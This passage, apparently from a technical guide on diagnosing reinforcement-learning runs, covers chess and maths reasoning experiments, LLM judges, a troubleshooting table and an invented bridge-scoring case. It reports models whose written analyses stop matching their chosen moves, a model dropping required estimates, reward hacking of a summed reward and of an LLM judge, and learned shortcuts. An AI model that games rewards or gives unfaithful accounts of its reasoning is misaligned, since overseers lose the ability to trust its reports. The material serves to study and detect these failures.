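Random numbers worked about as well as the model's own thoughts, so the content of the thoughts seems to have made almost no difference to whether moves were legal. This was already true before GRPO. Consistent with this, the thoughts were nearly identical from one board to another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992.

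GRPO taught the model to avoid penalised mistakes but did not make it a better player. In the study's main evaluation, legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none, though the larger test found five in 1,000. None of the 100 positions was a real checkmate, so the model may have learned never to announce one. It matched the engine's best move only 9–10% of the time, both before and after GRPO. The study concludes that the improvement comes from changes in the model's parameters, not from any use of the thoughts during play.

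Replacing the thoughts with zeros can mislead, because the model had never met an all-zero input. The collapse probably comes from that unfamiliar input rather than the loss of useful thoughts. Padding tokens did more harm than removing the thoughts altogether, probably for a similar reason. A tester should therefore include a replacement that resembles the model's usual inputs but carries no information, such as the average thought.

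A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because the model can still read the board in the prompt and may recover from it whatever the thoughts contained. The study also discusses Switch, a silent-reasoning system for mathematics. Its accuracy fell by 9.5 points when random numbers replaced its thoughts, and its developers concluded that the thoughts matter. Silent thoughts may matter more in some systems than in others, and the chess results come from a single training run.

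### Good moves with poor explanations

Testers can interfere with written reasoning in the same way. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format that lists several candidate moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. They then trained one copy with a reward for the quality of the chosen move, and another with that reward plus rewards for accurate claims in its analysis. A program checked those claims against the rules of chess and a chess engine.

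When the team reordered the estimated winning chances, the final move changed in 41.5% of positions for the copy with the move reward and 93.6% for the other copy. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the final move changed in 57.8% and 83.6% of positions respectively, a smaller difference. Reordering the estimates is the more informative test because a model can copy a move from its conclusion without using the analysis above it.

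The next table gives the results for two models with 8 billion parameters. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move that its own analysis rated highest.

| Model and measure | Fine-tuning only | With move reward | With rewards for moves and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, consistency | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
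| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, best move found | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, consistency | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

When trained with the move reward alone, the models chose much better moves, but their explanations got worse. The reward did not depend on the explanations, so training did not prevent this decline. The same happened in grade-school mathematics, where a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0% while its final answer agreed with its reasoning less often.

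Kim and colleagues interpret the 31.2% figure as the Llama model contradicting its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions, but some of these cases may be omissions instead. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, found the best move 54.6% of the time with a consistency of zero. Its error in estimating winning chances was the maximum possible, which is also the penalty for omitting the estimates, so it had probably stopped writing them.

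A model that explains its move poorly may still have chosen it well, just as a strong player may see a good move at once but justify it badly. The model may also have matched the position to familiar ones, as KinGPT perhaps does. We can't tell which from the explanation, but testing the model's moves on altered positions can help.

Better explanations don't guarantee more robust play either. Kim and colleagues removed the reminders of chess rules from the prompt and, in a separate test, let the models reason in any format. The copy trained with rewards for claims lost 2.0 and 4.8 points of accuracy, respectively, while the other copy lost 1.4 and 4.1. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the copy with rewards for claims as the more robust one.

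### Language models as judges

Many explanations are too loosely written for a program to check, so researchers often ask a language model to grade them. To test three such judges, Mittal and Arike took 450 mathematics solutions that people had marked correct at every step and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one.

When the judges saw only the step in question and what came before it, they caught 83–95% of the false steps but also rejected 10–30% of the original, correct ones. When they saw a whole solution, they named the exact faulty step in only 56–68% of cases and reported an error in 40–55% of the solutions that had none.

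Even the judge with the fewest false alarms on whole solutions would be hard to rely on. It flagged 94.2% of faulty solutions and 40.4% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were faulty, it would flag about 94 of them and about 364 of the 900 correct ones, so only about one in five flagged solutions would contain an error.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges often accept wrong answers when fluent reasoning accompanies them, and that well-written but misleading reasoning can fool even strong judges. Two leading reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested also tended to accept shortcut responses that reached the right answer. GPT-4o did poorly in their main experiment partly because its instructions included only the response and not the question with the hint.

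Model judges are more useful for comparing large groups of responses. Kim and colleagues had a person rate 50 chess explanations, and the resulting rankings correlated well with those of Claude Opus 4.6 (0.69 to 0.89). The model had a summary of the engine's analysis, so it did not have to assess the position alone.

Using a judge as the reward is riskier because the model learns to write whatever the judge rates highly. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a model with GPT-4o-mini's ratings, it began to write as if thinking aloud, with frequent self-questioning. Two other judges rated its explanations below those of the model trained on program-checked claims.

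### An order of diagnosis

A developer with a stalled run can save time by running the quickest tests first. Before training, pass@k shows whether the model ever reaches a correct answer, and short questions about single rules, such as the board-state questions in the chess experiments, show whether it has the necessary knowledge. The developer should also check that the program can read the model's answers. The smallest chess model in Kim's study, Qwen3-1.7B, scored zero throughout one run because every response broke the required format.

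During training, the developer can record the share of zero-signal groups for each type of problem, counting all-wrong and all-correct groups separately. Plotting held-out accuracy beside the training reward helps reveal memorisation, and scoring the same responses with a stricter verifier, as Helff and colleagues did, helps reveal shortcuts. Recording which problems the model starts or stops solving can reveal changes that do not show up in the average.

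Each part of the reward should be plotted separately. An early version of the reward in *The Weight of Silence* summed points for legal moves and points for good moves. The model learned to earn the legality points, and the quality of its moves fell.

Tests that alter the problem or the reasoning come last, since they only make sense once the model has some successes to lose.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
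|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero and many responses are cut off or unreadable | Response limit or answer format | Raise the limit or correct the format, then measure pass@k again |
| Reward stays at zero and the model fails questions about single rules | Missing fact or rule | State the rule in the prompt and measure pass@k again |
| Reward stays at zero but the model knows each rule | Skills it has never combined | Supply the first steps of a solution and plot the handoff curve |
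| Reward levels off and one type of problem produces only all-wrong groups | No signal for that type | Test the rules that only this type requires |
| Reward levels off although many groups have mixed results | Lucky guesses or unsound reasoning | Read the successful rollouts |
| Training reward rises but held-out accuracy does not | Memorised answers or an accidental clue | Change the numbers in training problems, then separately change only their wording |
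| Reward rises with the usual verifier but not with a stricter one | Faulty verifier | Read responses that pass only the usual one |
| Average stays level while individual problems change | Noise, forgetting or confusion between rules | Test one checkpoint twice, then measure retention between checkpoints |
| Score swings widely | Noise or too high a learning rate | Repeat the evaluation, then resume from an earlier checkpoint at a lower rate |
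| Answers survive altered problems but the explanations are poor | Reward that ignores the explanation | Alter a written step and see whether the answer changes |

Several causes can operate in the same run, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

### An invented run: scoring bridge hands

Suppose a developer wants a model to calculate scores in bridge, a card game in which one pair promises to win a certain number of tricks. The score depends on whether the pair fulfills this contract, whether the opponents have "doubled" the stakes, and whether the pair is "vulnerable," a status that raises some bonuses and penalties. Of the 1,000 training problems, 200 involve doubled contracts that fail by two or more tricks.

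Before training, the developer samples 64 attempts at each problem. The model solves most of the other problems at least once, but none of these 200. It answers questions about ordinary scoring well, but when asked for the penalty for a doubled, non-vulnerable pair that falls three tricks short, it always gives 300, twice the ordinary penalty, instead of the correct 500. With the table of penalties in the prompt, the model solves 70% of the 200 problems, so it can do the arithmetic but lacks the rule.

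The developer trains the model anyway to see what reward alone can do. The reward rises to 0.79 and stays there. By then, 78% of groups are all correct, 20% are all wrong and only 2% are mixed, so GRPO has almost nothing left to learn from. The all-wrong groups come almost entirely from the doubled contracts.

Accuracy on 500 held-out problems is only 60%, although they contain the same share of doubled contracts. The standard error is about two points, so the gap between 60% and 79% is too large to be noise. The developer tests two checkpoints with 16 attempts at each of these problems and finds that few results have changed, so forgetting is not the main cause.

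Next, the developer takes 200 training problems that the model solves and in which vulnerability affects the score. Changing the players' names hardly affects accuracy. Changing the contract and the number of tricks hardly affects it either, so the model hasn't just memorised the answers. But when the developer swaps the sentences that describe the two pairs, accuracy falls from 99% to 3%. The vulnerable pair happened to be described first in every training problem, and the model had learned to rely on that order.

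The run therefore has two faults, a missing rule and an accidental clue. To confirm that the rule is missing, the developer shuffles the sentences in all the training problems and briefly fine-tunes two copies of the original model, one on passages that explain the penalties and the other on the same amount of text about the history of bridge. After identical reinforcement learning, the first copy scores 95% on the held-out problems and the second scores 79%. Both trained on shuffled sentences, so the explanation of the penalties accounts for the difference.

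If the developer also wants to show the model's working to people learning the game, they can first change "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable" partway through a solution and let the model finish. If the score stays the same when it should change, the working doesn't explain how the model reached it, even though the score is right.
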